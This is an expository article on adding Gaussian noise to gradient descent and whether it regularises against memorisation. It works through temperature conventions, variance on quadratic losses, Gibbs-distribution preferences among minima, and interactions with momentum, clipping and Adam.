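# Gaussian noise in gradient descent as a regulariser against memorisation

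## Adding noise to gradient descent

Noisy gradient descent trains a machine-learning model by adding a small random error to each step of ordinary gradient descent. The error is drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero. Researchers have trained neural networks this way since the early 1990s, some to get a stuck run moving again and others to sample a range of plausible models instead of settling on one. The method is also known as a regulariser, a change to training that lowers the error on new data. *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth* (2021), a paper about networks that skip layers at random, calls it "a well-known technique to improve generalization". A common explanation is that the noise keeps a network from memorising its training examples.

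### The basic terms

A neural network has parameters, also called weights: numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts. Write them as one long list θ with d entries. For each training example x a loss ℓ(x; θ) measures how badly the network does on it, and the training loss L(θ) is the average of ℓ over all N examples. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of L, one per parameter. It points uphill, so gradient descent steps the other way:

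θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η scales the size of each step. Steps shrink to zero where the gradient is zero, and a minimum is a point of zero gradient where no nearby point has a lower loss.

Large networks have many minima, and *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that several of them can share the lowest possible training loss yet perform very differently on new data. Practitioners therefore measure two errors. Training error is the share of training examples the model gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Lowering test error is easy to confuse with narrowing the gap. If noise moves a network from 2% training error and 12% test error to 1% and 11%, test error has improved but the gap is still 10 points.

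A memorising minimum fits some training examples through adjustments specific to them. Suppose a photograph of a dog is mislabelled "cat". A network can lower its training loss by associating "cat" with a patch of carpet that appears only in that photograph, which doesn't help it classify other pictures. In *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025) take it as given that some parameters fit the training set but generalise poorly, and ask why training seldom ends there.

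The shape of the loss around a minimum also matters. With one parameter, the loss close to a minimum θ* is roughly L(θ*) + ½h(θ − θ*)², where the second derivative h is the curvature at θ*. With d parameters, the second derivatives form a d × d matrix, the Hessian H, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. A minimum is sharp when these curvatures are large and flat when they are small.

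Computing ∇L over the whole training set at every step takes a lot of computation, so most training uses a random subset, or minibatch, in a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average but differs from it on any given step. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) therefore treats SGD as plain gradient descent plus unbiased noise. This noise comes from the data, and its size and direction change as θ changes, whereas the experimenter chooses the size of injected Gaussian noise.

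### One noisy step

Noisy gradient descent uses the update

θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + ε), with ε from N(0, σ²I)

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each of the d coordinates gets an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. The noise is isotropic, with the same variance in every direction.

Suppose a model has one parameter and the loss L(θ) = 2θ², so the gradient is 4θ and the curvature is 4. With η = 0.01, a plain step from θ = 1 goes to 1 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.96. With noise of σ = 1, a draw of ε = −1.5 makes the gradient 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and the step ends at 0.975. A draw of ε = 0.5 gives 0.955. Over many draws at θ = 1, the average is still 0.96, with a standard deviation of ησ = 0.01.

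At the minimum, θ = 0, the gradient is zero and only the noise moves the parameter. One step moves it by about 0.01 in either direction and raises the loss by ½hη²σ² on average, which is 0.0002 here. With a curvature of 100, the same step raises the loss by 0.005, twenty-five times as much. Much of the interest in noise as a regulariser comes from this difference.

Noise that looks small for each parameter can be large overall. The noise vector ε typically has length about σ√d, where d is the number of parameters. With σ = 1 and a million parameters, its length is about 1,000, which may be much larger than the length of the gradient.

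### Three ways to write the noise

Authors scale the noise in different ways, and the same number can mean very different amounts of it. Zhu and colleagues put it inside the learning rate, as above. The alternative is to add it after the gradient step, outside the learning rate:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) + ξ, with ξ from N(0, s²I)

Theorists mostly prefer a third form, which Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, use:

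θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) + √(2η/β) z, with z from N(0, I)

Here β is the inverse temperature, and its reciprocal 1/β, the temperature, measures the noise against the downhill pull.

To convert, set the standard deviations of the random part of one step equal: ησ = s = √(2η/β). Squaring gives η²σ² = 2η/β, and so

β = 2/(ησ²) and 1/β = ησ²/2 = s²/(2η)

For η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the kick per step is s = 0.01, β is 2/0.01 = 200, and the temperature is 0.005. Substituting β = 200 into the third form gives √(0.02/200) = 0.01, which matches s.

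The factor η in the temperature comes from the variance that the noise adds per unit of training time. If one unit is 1/η steps, the downhill movement per unit does not depend on η. Each step adds a variance of η²σ², so 1/η steps add ησ². As η shrinks with β fixed, the path approaches a continuous random motion called Langevin dynamics. Raginsky and colleagues use the standard result that, under suitable conditions on the loss, the long-run distribution of Langevin dynamics is the Gibbs distribution, with density proportional to exp(−βL(θ)).

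The choice of convention matters once the learning rate changes. All three rows below describe the same algorithm at η = 0.01 but three different algorithms at η = 0.001.

| Quantity held fixed | β at η = 0.01 | β at η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, inside the learning rate | 200 | 2,000 |
| s = 0.01, outside the learning rate | 200 | 20 |
| β = 200 | 200 | 200 |

So a smaller learning rate lowers the temperature in the first case and raises it in the second. An experiment that varies η at fixed σ therefore also varies the temperature.

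Notation can also cause confusion. In Optax, an optimisation library for JAX, the function for noisy gradient descent has a parameter called `eta`, which is the initial variance of the noise, not the learning rate. Its default of 0.01 means σ starts at 0.1. With the learning rate of 0.003 in the documentation's example, β starts at about 67,000. A reader who mistook `eta` for the standard deviation would calculate a β 100 times too large.

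The temperature also depends on how the loss is defined. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, use a noise variance of twice the step size, which gives β = 1. Their loss is a sum over the training examples, plus a term for prior beliefs about the parameters. Rewritten for the average loss over N examples, the same algorithm has β = N. With 50,000 examples and η = 0.01, σ ≈ 0.00063, and the temperature is 250 times lower than in the worked case.

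### Noise in other places

Four procedures go by the name of training with noise, and they differ in what the noise touches.

With gradient noise, the algorithm computes ∇L at the actual parameters and then adds ε. With weight noise it shifts the parameters by a random δ first and computes the gradient there:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + δ)

*On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (2021) implements Gaussian model perturbation by combining the ordinary gradient with an average of the gradients at several copies of the parameters, each shifted by Gaussian noise. On the loss 2θ², the gradient at θ + δ is 4θ + 4δ, so the curvature, 4, multiplies the noise δ before it reaches the step. Noise added directly to the gradient is not scaled by the curvature.

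Label noise changes the targets before the gradient is computed, for example by adding a random number to each or by flipping some class labels. If a model predicts θx for an input x with target y, and the loss is ½(θx − y)², then the gradient is (θx − y)x, and an error ν in the label shifts it by −νx. The noise in the gradient therefore depends on the input, and is zero when x is zero. Input noise adds a random number to x instead, which changes even the average gradient because the gradient contains an x² term.

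The phrase "noise injection" refers to different procedures in different papers. *Noise Injection*, a theoretical paper, uses it for noise added to the inputs, while *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations* (2025) uses it for noise added to the weights when the gradient is evaluated.

*Effects of Noise on Convergence and Generalization in Recurrent Networks* (Jim, Horne and Giles, 1995) distinguishes cumulative noise, which stays in the weights, from noise that the algorithm removes before the next draw. Gradient noise is cumulative because the term −ηε becomes part of θ, where the next step starts. Weight noise in the form above leaves only its effect on the gradient. In the paper's simulations, cumulative noise worked best at lower amplitudes and had a narrower useful range.

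### Where the method came from

In 1908 the physicist Paul Langevin wrote an equation for the motion of a particle in a fluid, where a force pulls the particle, friction slows it and molecular collisions push it at random. When friction is strong enough that inertia can be ignored, the particle's velocity is proportional to the force plus the random pushes. Replacing the force with −∇L, the negative gradient of the loss, gives what machine-learning researchers call Langevin dynamics.

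Raginsky and colleagues credit Gelfand and Mitter (1991) with the guarantee that noise of the right size lets gradient descent escape local minima and eventually reach the global minimum of a sufficiently regular loss. The guarantee applies to training loss, and Raginsky and colleagues note that low training loss does not by itself mean low loss on new data.

Neural-network researchers took up noise at about the same time, for several reasons. Jim and colleagues cite 1992 work by Mpitsos and Burton, who added noise to the weight updates and got faster learning. Rognvaldsson (1994), in *On Langevin Updating in Multilayer Perceptrons*, found that adding noise to the weights during learning helped on problems where the initial curvature varies widely between directions. Work by Hinton and van Camp (1993) was more closely related to memorisation. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing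 the Description Length of the Weights*, they used Gaussian noise to limit how much information each weight can hold. They argued that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the training answers do.

*The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996), the early direct test of gradient noise, compared noise on inputs, outputs, weights and weight changes. Noise on weight changes is gradient noise added after the gradient is multiplied by the learning rate. It had practically no effect on generalisation, and neither did output noise. Input noise improved generalisation on both a regression and a classification problem, while weight noise helped only on the classification problem. The test covered two problems with the small networks of the time, so it doesn't settle whether gradient noise helps modern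 networks, but it is evidence against calling the benefit well known.

In *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding* (2002), Hinton and Roweis jittered the points of a two-dimensional map of their data after every update and reduced the jitter later on. They did this to find better optima of the mapping objective, not to improve generalisation. Welling and Teh (2011) used noise to sample from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution over parameters that the data leave plausible, and claimed "an in-built protection against overfitting". Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues brought decaying gradient noise to deep networks in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015). They reported that it helps to avoid overfitting and can also lower the training loss. They mostly explained the lower training loss, which they attributed to noise making a run explore more of parameter space. Optax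 cites their paper for its version of gradient noise.

### The claim as an argument

The belief that noise protects against memorisation needs three premises.

1. Memorising minima are sharper, or take up less volume in parameter space, than minima that generalise.
2. Noise makes a run leave such minima, or spend less time in them.
3. This happens at noise levels and training lengths that still allow a low training loss.

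So test performance improves.

Zhu and colleagues give a version of the first two steps, in which noise helps a run escape sharp, poor minima and move towards flatter ones that typically generalise well. But they argue for minibatch noise, which does better than isotropic Gaussian noise in their experiments.

The first premise is about the geometry of the loss, so whether it is true doesn't depend on adding noise. Sharpness is also different from volume. Along a single direction, a sharper minimum has less volume. The loss stays within 0.02 of its minimum for a distance of 0.1 on either side when the curvature is 4, but for a distance of only 0.02 when the curvature is 100. With many directions, a minimum can be very sharp along one, flat along the rest, and still have a large volume. Evidence about the largest curvature therefore doesn't necessarily apply to volume.

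The second premise can also be read in two ways. It could mean that a run eventually leaves a minimum, after a time that depends on how high the loss rises on the way out, or that it spends less time there on average over the long run. The Gibbs distribution describes those long-run averages, but it applies to a particular run only if the run is long enough to visit the alternatives. A run of ordinary length that starts near a memorising minimum may stay there even though the long-run distribution puts almost no weight on it.

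Lower test error is weak evidence for either premise, since noise can also help by leading training to a lower training loss, as Neelakantan and colleagues observed. A narrower generalisation gap is not enough either, because noise so strong that the model guesses at random brings the gap to zero.

The third premise is probably the hardest to meet. According to *Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026), getting within ε of the lowest loss (ε here is a tolerance, not a noise draw) requires a β of order d/ε. For a million parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 100 million, compared with 200 in the worked case. At η = 0.01, this β corresponds to σ ≈ 0.0014, about 700 times less noise per coordinate than in the worked case. The constants that govern how long the run needs to reach its long-run distribution can grow exponentially in β. Noise weak enough to permit a good fit may therefore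 be too weak to move a run out of a bad minimum in any feasible time, which is one reason practitioners often start with strong noise and reduce it.

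## How the noise accumulates over steps

Each draw of the noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average of the draws shrinks to zero over a long run, but the parameters depend on their sum, which has a standard deviation of σ√t after t independent draws. After 100 steps, the average has a standard deviation of σ/10, while the sum has one of 10σ. Curvature limits this growth, because the gradient pulls a displaced parameter back towards the minimum. The noise still raises the loss, because the loss increases in either direction from the minimum.

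### The recursion on a quadratic loss

Take the loss L(θ) = ½λθ², with curvature λ and its minimum at zero. The gradient is λθ, so one noisy step is

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ − ηεₜ

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ and then adds a fresh kick. Substituting the formula into itself t times gives

θₜ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗθ₀ − η[εₜ₋₁ + (1 − ηλ)εₜ₋₂ + … + (1 − ηλ)ᵗ⁻¹ε₀]

The term with θ₀ is the path of gradient descent without noise. Everything in the bracket has mean zero, so the average path over many runs equals the noise-free path. Bach (2026) derives the same result for any number of parameters in *Asymptotic analyses of stochastic gradient descent*, provided the distribution of the noise doesn't depend on where the gradient is taken.

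The variance follows from the bracket too. Variances of independent draws add up, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient:

Var(θₜ) = η²σ²[1 + (1 − ηλ)² + … + (1 − ηλ)²⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾]

When ηλ lies between 0 and 2, this geometric series converges to η²σ²/(1 − (1 − ηλ)²). The denominator equals ηλ(2 − ηλ), so the variance settles at

ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ))

When ηλ is above 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started, so the run diverges with or without noise. With many parameters, the formula holds separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian because the noise is isotropic.

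For η = 0.01 and σ = 1, a run that starts at the minimum spreads as follows.

| Curvature λ | Variance after 10,000 steps | Long-run variance | Steps to forget most of the start, 1/(ηλ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 10,000 |
| 0 | 1 | grows without limit | never |

In the top row, ηλ = 1, so each step cancels all of the previous displacement and leaves only the latest noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.01.

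Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested the formula with 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, at curvature 1. The formula matched the simulations at every stable learning rate. The usual continuous-time approximation, ησ²/(2λ), was acceptable only for ηλ below 1. It gives half the true variance at ηλ = 1 and a twentieth at ηλ = 1.9.

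Bach describes two phases of such a run: the effect of its starting point fades, and then it fluctuates. *The covariance of SGD iterates* (Peyré, 2026) separates the variance from the average squared distance to the minimum, which helps show when the first phase gives way to the second. A run that always starts at θ = 1 has zero variance at step zero, although it is far from the minimum. The average squared distance is the square of the mean plus the variance. For λ = 4, η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the squared mean is 0.96²ᵗ and the variance is 0.0013(1 − 0.96²ᵗ). They become equal after about 82 steps. Until then, the run looks like ordinary gradient descent. Afterwards, further steps bring it little closer to the minimum.

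A smaller learning rate reduces the long-run variance but delays the crossover. At η = 0.001 and the same σ, the variance is a tenth as large, and the crossover comes after about 1,120 steps. *Linear Stochastic Approximation* (2017) describes this trade-off for linear problems. For smooth losses that aren't quadratic, *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard bound on the average squared gradient with the same two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/(ηT) over T steps. The other is proportional to η times the noise variance, so longer training doesn't reduce it.

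### Directions with no curvature

Where λ = 0, nothing pulls the parameter back, so the noise added at each step remains in full and the variance after t steps is tη²σ². The parameter follows a random walk, so four times as many steps take it twice as far on average. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the variance reaches 1 after 10,000 steps.

Noise accumulates in a nearly flat direction almost as it does in a perfectly flat one. At λ = 0.0001 the variance would eventually settle at 50, but after 10,000 steps it is 0.99, almost the same as with no curvature. Over a run of t steps, a direction is effectively flat if its curvature is well below 1/(ηt).

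Networks with more parameters than training examples have many flat directions around a minimum. Liu and colleagues argue that noise acting in every direction sends such a model on an unconstrained random walk, so it can't be expected to generalise well. For example, suppose a model with two parameters predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, the loss is half the squared error, and the only training example has inputs (1, 1) and target 1. Every pair with θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 fits perfectly, and gradient descent from zero stops at (0.5, 0.5). The curvature is 2 in the direction where both parameters rise equally, and zero in the direction where one rises as much as the other falls.

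After 10,000 noisy steps with η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the training loss has risen by 0.0025 on average, but θ₁ on its own has a variance of about 0.5. For a new example with inputs (1, 0), the prediction is θ₁, so the noise adds about 0.25 to the expected loss, which is 100 times the increase in training loss.

Liu and colleagues point out that people usually add a small penalty on the squared size of the parameters, which raises every curvature by the same amount. If the penalty raises the curvature in a flat direction to λ = 0.01, the variance there levels off at 0.5. The penalty is also a regulariser, so an experiment that combines it with noise has to separate the two effects.

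Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, measured how parameters spread in small language models. In a model small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, the spread levelled off in steep directions and kept growing in nearly flat ones. They also started 50 runs from the same trained 6.6-million-parameter model and followed its 20 steepest directions, where the spread levelled off at a value proportional to the learning rate.

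These runs had minibatch noise but no injected noise, and the height was roughly the same at every curvature λ. Injected isotropic noise would give a height that falls as 1/λ. For minibatch training on least squares, Peyré derives a spread that is equal in all directions to first order in η. In that setting, the noise is stronger in steep directions, which offsets the stronger pull toward the minimum.

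### The cost in training loss

On the quadratic, the average loss above the minimum is ½λ times the variance:

½λ × ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)) = ησ²/(2(2 − ηλ)) ≈ ησ²/4

The curvature cancels, apart from the small term ηλ, because in a steeper direction a given displacement raises the loss more, but the noise produces smaller displacements. For η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the noise raises the loss by about 0.0025 on average in every curved direction.

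This narrows the gap between sharp and flat minima. A single noisy step from the minimum raises the loss twenty-five times as much at curvature 100 as at curvature 4. Over further steps, the increase stays at 0.005 at curvature 100, because each step removes the previous displacement, but grows to 0.0026 at curvature 4, where the displacements accumulate. So once a run has settled, noise raises the loss only a little more at a sharp quadratic minimum than at a flat one with the same number of curved directions, unless ηλ is close to 2. At λ = 190, for example, the increase is 0.05.

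The excess loss per direction is 1/(2β), half the temperature, which *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) identifies as the value for the Gibbs distribution in a quadratic well. It therefore changes in proportion to the temperature when the learning rate changes. Cutting η from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the excess loss to 0.00025 at fixed σ, but raises it to 0.025 if the noise isn't multiplied by the learning rate and stays the same size.

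Each curved direction adds 0.0025 to the loss, so a million directions at λ = 1 would add about 2,500 at σ = 1. For comparison, a classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3. A real network would leave the region where the quadratic approximation holds long before its loss reached 2,500.

To keep the extra loss under 0.01 in this example, σ must satisfy

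1,000,000 × 0.01σ²/(2 × 1.99) < 0.01

which gives σ below about 0.002. The corresponding β is about 50 million, within a factor of two of the value that the general rule β ≈ d/ε gave for the same tolerance.

If only 1,000 of the million directions have curvature 1 and the rest are flat, σ can be as high as 0.063. But after 10,000 steps, the displacement along each flat direction has a standard deviation of 0.063, and together these displacements move the parameters about 63 from their starting point. On an exact quadratic this movement does not raise the training loss, though the two-parameter model showed that it may raise the loss on new data.

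Dimension causes the same problem in privacy research, where noise hides the influence of individual training examples. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) notes that this makes large models hard to train privately, and proposes adding noise to fewer coordinates.

### Averaging the iterates

The fluctuations go in both directions, so an average of the parameters over many steps lies closer to the minimum than the latest parameters do. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) describes the classical version, Polyak–Ruppert averaging, which returns the mean of the iterates (the successive parameter values). On the quadratic, the total movement over n steps, θₙ − θ₀, equals −η times the sum of the terms λθₜ + εₜ. Divided by n, this movement becomes negligible in a long run, so the average of θ is about −1/λ times the average of the noise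 draws, and its variance is about σ²/(λ²n). At λ = 1 and σ = 1, averaging 10,000 steps gives a variance of 0.0001, one-fiftieth of the variance of the last iterate.

Deep-learning practitioners more often use an exponential moving average, which keeps a fraction ρ of the old average at each step and mixes in 1 − ρ of the current parameters. Hu and colleagues derive how much variance remains:

(1 − ρ)(1 + ρb)/((1 + ρ)(1 − ρb)), with b = 1 − ηλ

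An exponential moving average of the weights with decay ρ = 0.999 covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, it leaves 0.05% of the variance in directions with curvature 100, 9% at curvature 1 and 91% at curvature 0.01, because it removes fluctuations that reverse within about 1,000 steps and keeps slower ones. In a flat direction, where the weights follow a random walk, even averaging over all the steps leaves a third of the walk's variance.

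So averaging removes most of the training loss that the noise adds in steep directions, but it can't undo the model's drift along flat ones. In practice, an image generator with 675 million parameters that Hu and colleagues trained at a constant learning rate produced substantially worse images without the moving average. Their experiments, too, used minibatch noise.

Averaging the iterates can also regularise by itself. According to *Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent* (2018), a geometrically weighted average of the iterates in least-squares regression is equivalent, in expectation, to ridge regression, which penalises large parameters. This is because the parameters move slowly along low-curvature directions, so an average that includes early iterates stays near the starting point in those directions. The same thing happens without noise, so if a study adds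 noise and averaging together, better test error isn't evidence that the noise helped unless the study also tests averaging alone.

### Momentum, clipping and Adam

Most optimisers change the gradient before using it, which also changes any noise in it. The noise applied to the parameters may therefore differ a good deal from the σ that the experimenter sets.

Momentum adds a fraction μ of the previous step to the current one, so each noise draw also contributes to later steps. Its total effect is η(1 + μ + μ² + …) = η/(1 − μ). The gradient's effect grows by the same factor, so momentum acts like a larger learning rate. By the exact formula of Liu and colleagues, μ = 0.9 raises the long-run variance at curvature 1 from 0.0050 to 0.050. Lee, Zummo and Wu (2026) prove in *A Nonlinear Time-Series Theory for Constant-step SGD with Momentum* that, as the learning rate goes to zero, the factor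 1/(1 − μ) also holds for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere.

The factor depends on how the software defines momentum. *Understanding the Role of Momentum in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Gitman, Lang and colleagues, 2019) analyses a normalised form that multiplies each new gradient by 1 − μ. In that form the long-run variance doesn't depend on μ, to first order in η. Switching from the normalised to the unnormalised form at μ = 0.9, with η and σ unchanged, raises the temperature tenfold. When the noise is added directly to the parameters, outside the momentum, the same switch lowers the temperature tenfold, because it strengthens the gradient's pull by a factor of ten but doesn't amplify the noise.

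Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit down to that limit. Its effect depends on whether the algorithm clips before or after adding noise. Suppose the gradient has length 50, the limit is 1 and the noise vector has length 2. Without clipping, the noise is 4% as long as the gradient. If the algorithm clips and then adds noise, the noise is twice as long as the clipped gradient. Neelakantan and colleagues used this order and called clipping "crucial" in their experiments with program-learning networks, probably because large gradients would otherwise make the noise negligible. Near a minimum, where gradients are short, clipping does nothing and the variance formula still holds.

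Clipping after adding noise can be much more disruptive. With σ = 1 and a million parameters, a clipping limit of 1 shrinks both the noise and the gradient about a thousandfold, which has the same effect as cutting the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.00001.

Adam, the default optimiser for many networks, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Without noise, a parameter whose gradient is steadily 0.001 moves as fast as one whose gradient is steadily 0.01, since each gradient is divided by its own size. Injected noise adds σ² to the average squared gradient. With σ = 0.1, both divisors are close to 0.1, and the parameter with the smaller gradient moves about ten times more slowly than the other. *DP-AdamBC* (Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer, 2023) shows that when noise dominates the divisor, Adam becomes gradient descent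 with momentum and a rescaled learning rate.

They checked this on a text-classification task, training with minibatches, clipped gradients and added noise. Adam and rescaled gradient descent with momentum had almost identical training losses. In a separate test, they removed the noise and added only the corresponding constant to Adam's divisor. Performance still got worse as the constant grew, so changing the divisor does harm even without noise in the steps. They correct for this by subtracting the known noise variance from the average square, which improved final accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points.

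Under Adam, when noise dominates the divisor, the effective learning rate is about η/σ, so the temperature is about ησ/2 instead of ησ²/2. Raising σ tenfold then hardly changes the size of the random part of each step, but it shrinks the part that follows the gradient tenfold.

This makes some of the evidence for gradient noise harder to interpret. Neelakantan and colleagues used Adam for several of their experiments, with a noise variance that started at 1.0 and decayed. If the noise made up most of Adam's divisor early on, it also lowered the effective learning rate, which then rose as the noise faded. Some of the benefit may have come from that gradual start, and comparing runs with and without noise can't separate this from the noise's other effects.

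### Why a quadratic gives no preference among solutions

In linear regression with squared error, both the training loss and the test loss are quadratic. The average path of the noisy run equals the noise-free path, so at every step t

expected test loss with noise = test loss without noise + ½ tr(H_test Cₜ)

Here H_test is the Hessian of the test loss, Cₜ is the covariance matrix of the parameters, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The added term can't be negative, so injected noise never lowers the expected test loss of linear regression, whatever the noise scale, learning rate or stopping time. The noise also doesn't bias the run towards any particular perfect fit, because along a flat direction the parameters are equally likely to drift either way from the solution that gradient descent would have reached without noise.

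Any regularising effect of the noise itself must therefore come from curvature that varies from place to place. Hu and colleagues analyse a simple loss of this kind:

L(θ) = ½θ² + a(sin θ − θ), with a between 0 and 1

The loss has its minimum at zero, and its curvature is 1 − a sin θ. For a = 0.5, the curvature is 0.58 at θ = 1 and 1.42 at θ = −1. The parameter returns more slowly after noise moves it to the right than after noise moves it equally far to the left, so it spends more time on the right. Its long-run average is therefore positive, and averaging the iterates converges to that value instead of the minimum. Lee and colleagues find the same kind of gap between the average and the minimum with momentum, and Bach gives the gap's size as proportional to the learning rate when that rate is small.

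With a = 0.5, η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the parameter's average lies about 0.00125 to the right of the minimum, and its standard deviation is about 0.07. The shift is small, but it is towards lower curvature.

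## Which minimum constant noise favours

Under constant noise, a run keeps fluctuating around one minimum and, given enough time, crosses into others. The noise favours a minimum if the run spends a larger share of its steps there than in other minima. When the learning rate is small, the Gibbs distribution gives these shares in the long run, and the barriers between minima determine how many steps the run needs to reach them.

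### The Gibbs distribution

The density of the Gibbs distribution at a point θ is

p(θ) = exp(−βL(θ))/Z

where Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. At β = 1,000, a point whose loss is 0.001 higher than another's has 37% of its density. If the difference is 0.01, it has about 0.005%.

The formula comes from the balance between two flows in a large collection of independent runs with density p. The gradient moves the runs downhill, producing a flow of −p∇L. The noise spreads them from crowded regions into emptier ones, producing a flow of −(1/β)∇p. For the Gibbs density, ∇p = −βp∇L, so the second flow is +p∇L and cancels the first at every point. The density therefore does not change over time, even though each run keeps moving.

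In *Kramers' law*, a review of the mathematics of noisy motion between minima, Berglund (2011) assumes that the loss is smooth and grows fast enough as the parameters become large. Raginsky and colleagues make a similar assumption and point out that weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, can enforce it. Without this growth, a run could wander along a flat direction for ever, and there would be no long-run distribution.

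The cancellation also requires the noise to be isotropic and equally strong everywhere. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, stress that minibatch noise is neither, so it generally doesn't lead to a Gibbs distribution.

### Loss against volume

Each minimum has a basin, the region from which gradient descent leads to it. The weight of a basin is the total of exp(−βL) over that region. If the noise is weak enough that the run stays near the minimum, the quadratic approximation of the loss turns this total into a Gaussian integral:

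∫ exp(−β[L* + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*)]) dθ = exp(−βL*) × (2π/β)^(d/2) × det(H)^(−1/2)

Here L* is the loss at the minimum, and det(H), the determinant of the Hessian, is the product of its d curvatures. The factor exp(−βL*) is the height of the Gaussian bump. Along each eigenvector, the width of the bump is proportional to 1/√(βλ), and multiplying these widths gives the other two factors. The factor (2π/β)^(d/2) is the same for every minimum, so the weight is proportional to

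exp(−βL*) × det(H)^(−1/2)

Taking the logarithm and dividing by −β gives

L* + (1/2β) log det H

The minimum with the lowest value of this sum has the most weight. In the long run, noise therefore acts as if it added (1/2β) log det H to the loss, so a minimum's larger volume can make up for its higher loss.

Suppose one minimum has a curvature of 1 in every direction and another has a curvature of 0.01. At equal loss, the flat minimum has √(1/0.01) = 10 times the weight of the sharp one in one dimension, and 10^10 times the weight in ten dimensions. In d dimensions, the sharp minimum has more weight only if its loss is lower by more than (d/2β) log 100, which is about 2.3d/β.

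| Number of parameters | Weight of the flat minimum relative to the sharp one, at equal loss | Loss advantage the sharp minimum needs at β = 200 | The same at β = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.000000023 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 0.12 | 0.00000023 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^1,000,000 | 11,500 | 0.023 |

At equal loss, the ratio doesn't depend on β. Weaker noise leads to the same long-run preference, although it takes longer to get there.

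When the losses differ, the strength of the preference for the flatter minimum depends on how much the noise raises the training loss. With d curved directions, that increase is about d/(2β). If one minimum is 100 times flatter than another in every direction, the sharper one needs a loss advantage of 4.6 (log 100) times the increase to offset the preference. For noise weak enough to raise the training loss by only 0.01, the flatter minimum is no longer favoured once its own loss is 0.046 higher. The preference therefore matters most among minima with nearly the same training loss. The claim about memorisation concerns such minima, since a large network can fit its training data in many ways.

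*Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, 2018) derives the same trade-off for Bayesian posteriors, where β equals the number of training examples N. The ratio of parameters to examples determines how much volume counts relative to loss. With as many parameters as examples, the sharp minimum in the example above needs a loss 2.3 lower than the flat one's to have equal weight. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3, so by this formula a flat minimum that only guesses would have about as much weight as a perfect fit 100 times sharper in every direction.

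Minima with lower loss may also have smaller volume. According to *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks* (2018), lower minima are narrower in a random model of a network's loss. The effect weakens with depth, and in very deep networks low minima are almost as wide as high ones. Where the effect is strong, noise that leads to larger volume also leads to a worse fit.

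### What counts as volume

Ranking minima by determinant can give a different order from ranking them by largest curvature. Suppose one minimum has curvatures 100 and 0.01 and another has curvatures 2 and 2. The first is fifty times sharper in its steepest direction, but its determinant is 1, compared with 4 for the second, so at equal loss the first has twice the weight. A penalty on the sum of the curvatures, which some other kinds of noise produce, would favour the second.

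The number of minima also matters. A flat minimum in ten dimensions may have 10^10 times the weight of one sharp minimum, but if there are more than 10^10 sharp minima at the same loss, a run spends most of its time in sharp ones. There may well be more ways to memorise a training set than to find the underlying pattern, and the weight of a single basin does not account for this.

A more basic problem is that large networks have many directions with no curvature. If even one curvature is zero, det(H) is zero and the formula gives an infinite weight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation assumes no zero curvatures, and that a full analysis would need the actual volume of the basin.

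Measuring how far each flat direction extends roughly repairs the formula. A flat stretch of length 1 contributes a factor of 1 to the weight, whereas a direction with curvature λ contributes √(2π/(βλ)). At β = 1,000 and λ = 1, the curved direction contributes 0.08, so replacing it with the flat stretch multiplies the weight by 12.6. At β = 100,000, the replacement multiplies it by 126. The preference for flat directions grows as the noise weakens, unlike the preference between two curvatures. Among perfect fits, weak noise should therefore favour those with the most directions in which the parameters can move without harming the fit.

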